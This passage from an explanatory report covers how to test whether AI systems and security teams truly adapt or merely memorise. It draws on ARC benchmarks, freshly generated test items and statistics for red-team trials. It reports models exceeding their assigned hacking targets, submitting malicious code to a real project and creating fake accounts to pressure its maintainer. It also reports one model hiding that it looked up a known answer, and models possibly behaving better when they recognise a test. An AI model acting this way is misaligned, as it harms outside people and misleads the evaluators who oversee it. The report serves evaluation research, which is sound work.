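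Defenders learn something from the replay, but it doesn't measure what they retain. To measure that, testers would have to return unannounced some months later with a variant of the attack, much as researchers test an updated filter on variants that are new to it. A three-year interval is too long for this, since staff and systems will have changed by then, and it produces far too few results to show a trend. The ECB cites cost and effort as reasons for not testing more often.

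The threat may also be less new than it appears, because the intelligence provider builds its scenarios from the known methods of known attackers. The test therefore shows how defenders respond to an unexpected attack of a familiar kind. A company can supplement it with cheaper exercises. The Cloud Security Alliance, for example, recommends discussing a made-up scenario in which several serious incidents occur in the same week. Such an exercise can reveal whether people know who is responsible for each decision, though talking through a shutdown takes less time than carrying one out.

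### When speed does harm

All three clocks reward speed, but a hasty repair can do as much damage as an attack. This objection became more urgent in November 2026, when failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the US National Security Agency (NSA), among others. A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights across the country for more than four hours. The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes how the race to patch vulnerabilities uncovered by AI tools can itself cause failures.

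The outages are weaker evidence against speed than they first appear. The government and the companies found no sign that the failures were linked or that attackers caused them. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had been installing since the summer, which does not look like an emergency patch. The clearest evidence against speed is the NSA's outage, which the director of national intelligence attributed to urgent patching after a warning about PHP, a programming language behind many websites, although the agency itself described the work as "scheduled routine maintenance".

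The mechanism is still plausible. In The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), the technology chief of a security company says that emergency patches now reach core systems within hours, often without full testing. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

Waiting is also dangerous. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that attackers can now exploit a new flaw within hours, and that every published patch helps them because they can use AI tools to work out what it fixed. It advises companies to reconsider how much downtime they will accept for patching. But few flaws require such haste. Of the 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, attackers are known to have used 1,363, or about 1.4%.

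Suppose a company receives 1,000 patches a year. A patch installed within a day has a 3% chance of breaking something. Testing it for a week first lowers the chance to 0.5%. Each failure interrupts service for four hours.

| Policy | Expected failures | Service lost | Mean time to patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush everything | 30 | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Test everything | 5 | 20 hours | 168 hours |
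| Rush the 50 most dangerous, test the rest | 6.25 | 25 hours | 161 hours |

The third policy closes the most dangerous holes within a day and loses only five more hours of service than testing everything. But its mean time to patch is almost as long as the second policy's and far longer than the first's, so a company that wanted a good score would rush every patch. Separate averages for urgent and ordinary patches would solve this, provided the analysis picks the right 50 patches as urgent. An analysis that takes a few hours longer but sorts the threats correctly may therefore be worth the delay.

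Temporary measures reduce the conflict, since staff can usually reverse a blocking rule more easily than a change to a core system. But Ghanem warns that blocking suspicious traffic in a factory may stop production. In Ghanem's simulated system, a separate safety check must approve every action first, and if the check fails, the system takes a harmless action instead, such as closer monitoring. Ghanem reports false alarms and the burden on operators alongside detection times.

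A scorecard for an organisation could do the same by adding the share of security changes that fail and the service lost as a result. Software teams already track something similar. Brown reports that in 2023 a large annual survey of software teams replaced its general recovery time with the time needed to recover from a failed release. Resilience curves can also include these losses if the organisation keeps measuring after the attack ends and counts an hour of service lost to its own patch the same as an hour lost to an intruder.

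## Telling adaptation from memorised compliance

A security team that has rehearsed an exercise will record excellent times in it, just as a model that has practised a benchmark will get an excellent score. Neither result shows what would happen with an unrehearsed threat or an unpractised task. *Memorised compliance* means passing a test thanks to earlier knowledge of its items, their type or the test situation. Each kind of knowledge calls for a different countermeasure:

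| Known beforehand | An AI model | An organisation before an audit | How a tester can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item itself | A program replays recorded human moves in a public game | Staff learn the answers to last year's interview questions | Use new items of the same type |
| The type of item | Developers train the model on huge numbers of similar puzzles | Staff practise on fake phishing emails from one supplier and learn to spot its templates | Use a new type that needs the same skill |
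| The test situation | The model works out that it is in a safety test and behaves more carefully | Managers learn the inspection date and put extra analysts on shift | Compare open tests with disguised ones |

The replay program in the first row is a real one that ARC Prize released with its benchmark of small video games. It scores 100% on all 25 public games but cannot learn a new one. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize therefore keeps public-game scores off its official leaderboard.

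A team that has drilled its response to ransomware is better prepared for it, and an auditor may want to know that. But its test score is misleading if someone takes it as evidence that the team can handle threats it has not drilled.

### How models absorbed ARC-AGI-1 and 2

ARC Prize's first two benchmarks consist of static puzzles. A few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, and the solver applies it to another grid. The official test puzzles were private and each had its own rule, so a model could hardly memorise the answers. But ARC Prize concluded that recent models had absorbed both benchmarks in training.

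Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test software presents the grids as numbers, and the prompt mentions neither the benchmark nor any colours. But in its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC puzzles use for those numbers. It couldn't have worked out these colours from the numbers alone, so it had almost certainly seen them in training.

This is good evidence of exposure but weak evidence of an inflated score. The public puzzles use the same code, so a model could learn it without seeing a private one, and knowing that 3 means green doesn't help it find a puzzle's rule. *ARC Prize 2025* acknowledges that the foundation can't tell how much the exposure helped. The evidence of exposure is more direct for other models. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were trained on public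 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

Practising on puzzles like the public ones could help a model solve private ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do this. A developer asks a model to invent more puzzles in the style of the public ones and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to them. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. Eventually almost any private puzzle resembles several the model has practised, so the model has little left to work out.

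ARC Prize can't inspect the large companies' training data, so this remains a hypothesis about their models. Competition entrants openly use synthetic puzzles. NVARC, which won in 2025, relied on them heavily but scored only 24% on ARC-AGI-2, so training on them did not guarantee a high score, at least with a small model.

### Keeping new tasks different

ARC Prize gave developers less to imitate in ARC-AGI-3 than in ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public puzzles for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one. The private games also rely mostly on mechanics that the public ones lack, so practising on imitations of the public games should help less. But the private games are harder, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that a system had memorised the public ones.

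ARC Prize's program-length check flags two games as too similar if a joint solution is at least 50% shorter than two separate ones combined. This is more lenient than it sounds. Suppose the shortest solutions to two games have 400 and 600 lines, and 300 lines do the same job in both. A joint program then needs 700 lines, 30% fewer than the combined 1,000, so the check counts the games as different even though three quarters of the shorter solution also works in the other game.

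The pair would fail the check only if a joint program of 500 lines or fewer solved both games. That program would also solve the second game on its own, so the shortest solution to that game could not be 600 lines long. If the separate solutions are as short as possible, the joint program can be 50% shorter than the two combined only when all three programs have the same length. Taken literally, the check therefore catches little more than near-copies, unless the separate programs are longer than necessary. A threshold of 20% would have caught the pair in this example.

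Whatever the threshold, designers can check a new game only against games they know about, not against those a company has generated privately for training.

### Generating fresh items

A tester can produce new items for every test instead of protecting a fixed set. Two well-known early examples used school mathematics. GSM1k (2024) consisted of new problems written to match GSM8K, a popular public test. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, though the leading models of the time did hardly any worse. GSM-Symbolic turned existing problems into templates and varied the details, and even small changes caused errors.

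Later tests apply the idea to other abilities. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline to answer when the documents supplied with a question are flawed. Its software takes an answerable question and introduces a flaw in one of 176 ways, for example by giving two contradictory revenue figures. The model should then refuse and identify the problem.

One version starts from 100 questions that all the leading models in the study had answered correctly, so a failure on the altered question can't come from the original being too hard. The best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, handled 73.0% of the flawed cases correctly. It scored 36.1% in the other version, which uses several documents per question. These results from 2025 models show a weakness in judging evidence rather than memorisation, since spotting the flaw is a new task.

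Generated items need checking too. Muhamed and colleagues had several models write the variants and kept only those that every model approved. In this version, the models approved an average of 91.0% of their own variants but 82.1% of each other's. A human expert accepted 93.1% of a sample of the final items, so a few faulty ones remained.

The study also calculates how memorisation weakens a fixed test. Let n be the number of items, ε the error a tester can tolerate and Δ the largest shift between the original score and the system's current true level. As long as Δ is smaller than ε, the chance of a larger error is at most:

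fixed test, all rounds together: 2 × e^(−2n(ε − Δ)²)

fresh test, each round: 2 × e^(−2nε²)

With 1,000 items and a tolerance of 5 points, both limits are 1.3% if there is no shift. A shift of 3 points raises the fixed test's limit to 90%, and for shifts of 5 points or more, the formula gives no guarantee. The fresh test's limit stays at 1.3% per round, although the risks can add up to as much as 13% over ten rounds.

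This guarantee does not cover a model trained on practice items from the same generator. Muhamed and colleagues published their complete generator, so a developer could produce any number of these items. The model would then do well on fresh items, and the test would correctly measure its skill, but that skill might not extend beyond the test.

### Using a known rule in a new way

*PotARCin*, published in September 2026, keeps the old puzzles but asks different questions about them. In the standard ARC test, a model only has to produce the right output grid. Someone who has understood the rule should also be able to use it in related ways, so Beger and colleagues added five tasks:

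- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge which of five examples follow it
- create a new example
- repair a faulty one
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

They tested five models on 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The share of puzzles on which a model passed all five tasks was 25 to 52 points lower than its score on the standard question. Three of the models show how much the ranking changed:

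| Model | Standard question (%) | All five further tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 |

Part of the fall is arithmetic, since a system that passes each of five tasks 90% of the time, independently of the others, passes all five only 59% of the time. A further test of whether variety itself exposed more failures used 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything, with the number of questions held fixed. Five different tasks exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for the same kind of task repeated five times. Variety therefore exposed more failures, but repetition would also have exposed most of them. GPT-5.4 is inconsistent between runs. It passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one full run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both sets.

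Beger and colleagues also argue that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model's program was right but its answer to another task was wrong, the program and the answer agreed in only 21.1% of cases. This figure was bound to be low, because a wrong answer nearly always conflicts with a correct program. The model also did each task in a new conversation, without seeing the program it had written.

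On 50 newly made puzzles, every model's score for all five tasks was between 1% and 8%. The new puzzles were harder than the old ones, so this drop is not clear evidence of memorisation. The researchers place the new puzzles between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty, based on their own impression and a check that at least one colleague could answer the standard question. Faulty examples were also harder to spot, with models accepting 47% to 71% of the human-made errors in the new puzzles, compared with 8% to 31% in the old ones. The models date from early 2026 and mostly ran at low reasoning effort, so the scores are probably well below what the best systems could do by December.

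An auditor can use this method without inventing a new attack, by planting a mistake in a copy of a team's response plan. A team that can recite the plan should also be able to find the mistake.

### An invention that newer models already knew

A test item that one model has not seen may be in its successor's training data. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models try to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch compared their methods with SDPO, a technique from a recent paper by human researchers that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's achieved no real improvement.

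While Epoch AI was finishing its report, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, but it had searched the supplied code for "SDPO" and based its method on a partial version of the technique, without mentioning this in its write-up. Owen and Bye therefore attribute its score mostly to memorisation, though someone who saw only the scores might have thought Astra was more inventive than the other models.

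Astra may also be better at research, and a comparison between two models can't separate ability from prior knowledge. Epoch AI ran a cleaner comparison by giving Fable 5 the text of the paper, so the same model attempted the task with and without the answer. Fable 5 did not match the published result even with the paper, and neither did the newer models that seemed to remember it. A low score therefore doesn't prove that an item was new to a system, because a model may know a method and still fail to carry it out.

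This test covered only one invention, so it provides little evidence of how often models could invent others. For any such test, though, evaluators should record when each item became public and when each model's training data ends, and retire an item once a model's training data extends past the date the item became public.

### Recognising the test

A system can also detect that it is being tested without having seen the items or anything like them. This matters most for tests of behaviour, where a system may be able to predict how the tester wants it to act.

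In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its assigned targets. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

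Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They stopped the model just before the attack and edited its summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when asked whether an attack would harm someone. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A questionnaire about the rules would have given the wrong impression of how this model behaves, as it might with employees who can recite a policy they ignore.

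AISI then put eight models through 100 other simulated hacking exercises. The table shows how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it held back:

| Model | Attempted delivery (%) | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Harmful or not allowed |
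| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked difficult, so it might attack given a better opportunity.

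Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 behaved far better, but they also suspected much more often that the exercise was testing their alignment, meaning whether they respect the limits set for them. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

Suppose an old model attacks in 60% of runs and never suspects a test, while its successor attacks in 6% of runs and suspects a test in 90%. The successor may be much safer, attacking in 6% of runs whether or not it suspects a test. Or it may be just as dangerous, attacking in 60% of the runs where it suspects nothing and in none of the rest. Both cases give a total of 6%, since 60% of 10% is 6%.

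Looking only at runs without signs of suspicion should distinguish the two cases, but a model's output may not include everything that influences it. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers described a test of alignment, although the idea had come up unprompted in only 2% of runs. The question may have led to some of those answers. Runs without suspicion may also differ in other ways, such as being more realistic or offering fewer chances to attack. Testers outside the company don't have a version of the new model with the better alignment but without the greater suspicion.

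Another kind of suspicion can make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. A model that believes nobody can get hurt may attack more readily than it would in reality, so Astra's 32% may be too high. Its attacks still went beyond its instructions. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated. Good behaviour by a model that has recognised the test deserves less confidence.

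The direct solution is to measure how recognising a test changes behaviour. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term *evaluation invariance* for how similarly a model behaves whether or not it believes it is being tested. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A tester could estimate this by running the same scenario with and without obvious signs of a test. For organisations, the unannounced test attacks on banks under EU rules serve the same purpose.

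### A diagnostic procedure

To find out how much of a good score depends on preparation, a tester can take four steps:

1. Test the system on familiar items, which it may have seen or practised.
2. Test it on new items of a different type that should be equally difficult.
3. Show it five solved examples of the new type, then test it on further new items.
4. Give the familiar and new items to a control group that has prepared for neither.

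Suppose the system scores 95% on familiar items, 60% on new ones and 85% on new ones after five examples. If all three sets are equally difficult, the differences have a clear meaning:

| Comparison | Difference | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar items and new items | 35 points | How much of the score depends on preparation |
| New items before and after examples | 25 points | How much the system gained from five examples |
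| Familiar items and new items after examples | 10 points | How much preparation still helps |

The system lost 35 points and regained 25 of them (71%), so it depends heavily on preparation but also adapts quickly. A second system that scored 95%, 60% and 62% would depend on preparation just as much but hardly adapt. The two systems would score the same on a test with only familiar items, and also on one that added new items but no examples.

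A difference in difficulty between the familiar and new items can distort these results. If the control group scores 80% on the familiar items and 65% on the new ones, the new items are about 15 points harder, and only about 20 of the 35 points come from preparation. If it scores 65% on the familiar items and 80% on the new ones, the new items are easier, and the effect of preparation is closer to 50 points. These corrections are rough, because a strong system may lose fewer points on harder items than a weak one.

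The same problem affects the gain. If the items used after the examples happen to be 10 points easier than those used before, only 15 of the 25 points come from learning. The tester can prevent this by dividing the new items between the two steps at random.

For a language model, the control group could be people who don't know the benchmark, or an older model whose training ended before the familiar items became public. For a security team, it could be a comparable team that has not rehearsed the familiar attacks. The team's score might be the share of simulated attacks it contains within 24 hours. The five examples might be reports of earlier attacks of the new type.

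Testing with further sets of items can separate the causes of a difference. If the system scores 90% on fresh items of the familiar type, about 5 points of the 35-point difference come from knowing the items themselves and 30 from practice with the type. The five examples may have taught the system only how to lay out its answers, which the tester can check by showing it five examples with the same layout but an unrelated rule. If these alone raise the score from 60% to 68%, about 8 points of the 25-point gain come from the layout.

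The system may have recognised the test in every step, so these comparisons cannot show whether it did. The tester therefore also has to present some of the new items as ordinary work. If the system scores 60% in an open test but 50% on equally difficult items presented as ordinary work, 10 points of its score depend on knowing that it is being tested.

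## Making scores from different unseen cases comparable and precise

All of these comparisons use up test cases. A case stays new for one test, or for a few if the tester can keep it secret, so systems tested in different years face different cases. If system A handles 72% of last year's new cases and system B handles 61% of this year's, B may be worse or its cases may be harder. Running A on this year's cases would show which, but A may no longer be available.

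Testers therefore need another way to put different cases on one scale. They also need enough cases, because a score from only a few can be far off by chance.

### People as a common reference

A tester can use people's results as the common reference, as ARC Prize does with its games, but this works only if similar people take both tests. If this year's group is better educated and scores higher on cases that are no easier, the tester will wrongly conclude that B had an easier test.

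Records of human test-takers often lack the detail needed to rule this out. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes one such dataset, ReliabilityBench, with answers from 189 residents of the US and the UK. The dataset includes demographics for the group as a whole (64% women, aged 19 to 78) but not for individuals. The researchers could therefore use it to calibrate the difficulty of questions, but not to compare models with particular groups of people. Two sets that are equally hard for people can also differ in difficulty for models, which still miscount objects in simple pictures.

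### Measuring the complexity of an environment

Researchers in DARPA's SAIL-ON programme wanted to compare novelties across environments as different as board games and image recognition. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes complexity, the range of things that can happen in an environment, from difficulty, the challenge that one novelty poses there. It divides complexity into an intrinsic part, which belongs to the environment, and an extrinsic part, which depends on the agent's goals, plans and skills.

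One of their examples is an underwater robot developed in a simulator, where every change in a sensor reading reflected a real change. In the sea, readings fluctuate constantly, and a robot like this can get stuck making new plans. Engineers had to group similar readings before it could work in open water. The problem would have arisen whatever the robot's task, so it comes from intrinsic complexity.

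The framework lists the components a measure should account for, but it doesn't yet turn them into a number. The extrinsic part would differ between two agents facing the same novelty, so only the intrinsic part could serve as a common scale. The "task theory" that Bieger and colleagues called for in 2016 is still mostly missing for changes to an environment.

### Rating what each task demands

There has been more progress with written tasks. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) use ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels") to rate every task from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two measure how long a task takes and how unusual it is. GPT-4o assigns the ratings using written rubrics. On a sample of tasks,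 its agreement with the consensus of five people averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only tasks on which no other demand is higher. Unlike a percentage score, this doesn't depend on how many hard cases the test happens to contain. The made-up figures below show how systems A and B could have got their scores:

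| Demand level | Share of last year's cases (%) | A's success (%) | Share of this year's cases (%) | B's success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 95 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 80 |
| 4 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| All cases | 100 | 72 | 100 | 61 |

B is better at every demand level and scores lower only because most of its cases were hard. A reaches 50% at a level of about 3.5 and B at about 3.9.

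The same ability can also produce very different scores on real benchmarks. A small DeepSeek model with a quantitative reasoning ability of 4.5 scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, both mathematics tests. A typical GSM8K question demands level 2, while OlymMATH Hard demands levels around 4 and 5 on some scales, so both scores are consistent with that ability.

The ratings can also help predict success on tasks a language model has not yet tried. For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model on past results and the demand ratings. They measured its predictions by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

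| Questions to predict | AUROC | Average gap between predicted and actual success rates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 |
| Questions from withheld tasks | 0.81 | 2 |
| Questions from withheld benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 |

The last row is the closest to real novelty. An AUROC of 0.75 is high enough to help estimate how a model will do on a batch of unfamiliar tasks, but too low to rely on in a single important case. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives a higher figure of about 88% accuracy on new tasks. This appears to be the AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and AUROC is not the share of predictions that are correct.

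ADeLe could help a tester separate novelty from difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), the study's preprint, defines *atypicality* as how uncommon a task is, or how unlikely it is to have appeared online, in textbooks or in tests. If two sets of tasks have the same ratings on the other scales but differ in atypicality, the difference in a model's success rates suggests how much it depends on familiarity. But GPT-4o estimates the atypicality rating without checking any model's training data.

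The current scales cover only text, and the test set has very few good tasks at level 5 or above, which would be needed to measure the strongest models of late 2026. An ability level also describes a system at a single point in time, so it doesn't show how fast the system learns.

### Adaptive testing is something else

In *adaptive testing*, it is the test that adapts. The software chooses each question according to how well the test-taker has done so far, as some school and university entrance tests do. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply this to language models. They estimate the chance of a correct answer as

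P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger models. A question provides a² × P × (1 − P) units of information about the model's ability. With a = 1, a question of matching difficulty (P = 50%) provides 0.25 units, while one so easy that the model gets it right 95% of the time provides about 0.05. One well-chosen question is therefore worth about five easy ones. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the method gave steadier and more valid results than random selection with a fiftieth of the questions.

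The model being tested gets no feedback to learn from, so a frozen filter could take an adaptive test just as well as one that updates. The method is also hard to use with unseen cases. Hofmann and colleagues estimated a and b from 102 earlier models' results, and running a secret case on a hundred models would make it much less secret. ADeLe needs only the text of a task, but sending a secret task to GPT-4o for rating discloses it to a company whose models may later take the test. Using an open model on the tester's own computers would be safer.

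### How many cases a clean result needs

Suppose a system fails on a share p of new cases. The chance that it gets through n independent cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n. With no failures in 1,000 cases, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. With no failures in ten cases, the limit is about 30% by this rule and 26% by the exact formula, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

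A single case provides very little evidence about the failure rate. If a bank's defenders catch the testers in one unannounced exercise, the bank can rule out only failure rates above 95%. If it holds an exercise every three years, three successes in a row take six years, and the failure rate could still be as high as 63%.

### A thousand trials of ten novelties

The 3/n rule assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose a tester invents ten types of novelty, runs each 100 times with small variations and sees no failures. Treating these as 1,000 independent cases would put the failure rate below 0.3%. But a system that always fails on 20% of novelty types and never fails on the others would pass all 1,000 trials if none of the ten types were among those it fails on. With types chosen at random, the chance of this is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%.

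Results are usually less uniform than this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction from survey statistics:

effective number of trials = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of trials per novelty. The correlation ρ is 0 if trials of the same novelty are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always have the same result. The table applies the correction to 1,000 clean trials:

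| Correlation ρ | 10 novelties, 100 trials each: effective trials | Highest plausible failure rate (%) | 100 novelties, 10 trials each: effective trials | Highest plausible failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 92 | 3.2 | 526 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 14 | 182 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 26 | 100 | 3.0 |

These limits are approximate, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that includes the clustering directly. Even so, adding novelties clearly improves precision more than repeating the same ones. With a correlation of 0.5, even a million trials of the same ten novelties would give only as much information as 20 independent trials, while spreading the original 1,000 trials over 100 novelties would give as much as 182. The same applies to recovery curves. Hundreds of games after one rule change show precisely how an agent copes with that change, but they are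 only one observation of how it copes with new rules.

### What a laboratory may claim

Kaur works out how many independent trials without a failure a laboratory needs before it can make a given claim. The answer depends on the failure rate it wants to rule out:

| Claim after a clean result | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of this failure rate, against half of it, have fallen by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
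| A system with this failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds have fallen to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds have fallen to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The second row applies the 3/n rule in reverse. A test of any size with no failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate, so a laboratory that can't reach any of these numbers may still report that limit.

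The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. Such tests can support useful claims about failures that occur once in 100 prompts, but they are far too small for failures that occur once in 10,000. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as a practical maximum. For failure rates below about 0.0014%, even 100,000 trials without a failure would not halve the odds, so Kaur argues that laboratories should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of larger tests.

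Showing that one system is safer than another takes still more trials. If the old model fails on 1% of prompts and the new one on 0.5%, a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the chance is 23%. A model that passes all 520 probably fails less than 0.6% of the time, but this doesn't show that it is safer than the old model.

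An expert who sends 100 attack prompts, each based on the last answer, should be counted as having run one trial. But one such trial can provide a lot of evidence. Suppose the expert breaks 90% of weak defences and 10% of strong ones. If the attack fails, the odds that the defence is weak fall to a ninth of what they were. A fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to reduce by as much the odds that a system's failure rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05%. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and a real tester would have to measure their own success rates on systems with known strengths and weaknesses. Kaur notes that laboratories often have suitable weak systems but almost never report how often their testers break them.

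Published results are rarely detailed enough for such calculations. In nine published safety documents, Kaur found only one result with both an exact number of failures and an exact number of trials. That result, in Anthropic's report on Claude 2, was four failures in 328 prompts, but the company sampled five answers per prompt, so readers can't work out what share of answers was harmful. None of the nine documents reported how much related trials resembled one another.

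These limits apply only to cases like those in the test. Kaur points out that a test with no failures puts no limit on failures in use unless the tester can show that the test cases are related to the cases the system will meet in use. Nobody can draw a random sample of next year's attacks. A system that handles 299 independent novelties without failing probably fails on less than 1% of the novelties that this tester would invent, but attackers may invent different ones.

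### Right once and right every time

Repeated trials of similar cases add little evidence about other novelties, but they do show whether a success is reliable. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, test this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The Google DeepMind benchmark appeared in November 2026, with results for 18 models:

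| Measure | Five best models (%) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers on a single try | 96 to 98 |
| Families solved when a model has four tries | 100 |
| Families with every variant right on all four tries | 80.5 to 92.4, average 85.8 |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). Across all 18 models, the gap between the last two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

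The strictest measure requires 16 correct answers per family. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would pass only 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). Models actually passed about 86% of families on average, which means that their errors cluster in certain families. The same models could solve every family given four tries, so the errors don't reflect a complete inability. Across the models, 73% of errors came from misreading pictures, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

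If a safeguard showed the same pattern, a single attack would fail 97% of the time, but an attacker who tried every variant four times would get through in about 14% of families.

The test behind the 86% concentrates on known weak spots, so the score doesn't describe everyday questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The 544 questions belong to 136 families, so the margin of error for a single model's score of 86% is about six points either way, wider than the number of questions might suggest. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that DeepMind accounts for this by resampling whole families when it calculates its margins.

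### Replacing spent cases

New cases cost money. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, offered $500,000 in prizes for questions that the best models couldn't answer. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, the prizes were $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. This averages $200 for each of the 2,500 questions in the finished test, not counting the work of reviewers or of unpaid contributors who wrote questions in exchange for co-authorship.

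At that price, the 299 cases needed to rule out a 1% failure rate would cost about $60,000 per round of testing. Truly different kinds of novelty would probably cost more, since a new type of attack or a new game takes longer to create than an exam question. DeepMind is trying a cheaper method for Humanity's First Exam. It is holding a public contest, with $50,000 worth of merchandise as prizes, for everyday questions that leading models still get wrong.

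Keeping cases secret keeps them usable for longer, although they can still leak. It also prevents outsiders from checking them, as happened with SAIL-ON's novelties. As a compromise, DeepMind published 112 of its 544 questions and kept the rest private. It chose the public questions to reflect the mix of the whole test, so outsiders can use them to estimate how many private ones are faulty. The estimate is rough because the sample is small. Even if outsiders find no faults in the 112, up to 3% of the questions could still be faulty.

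Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep the secret cases and control access to them, and that outside evaluators check whether the test is large and varied enough to support the claims made from it. A tester can also publish cases when it retires them, which lets outsiders check the old scores but gives developers more material for practising on the next test.

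## How assurance schemes have tried to assess adaptation

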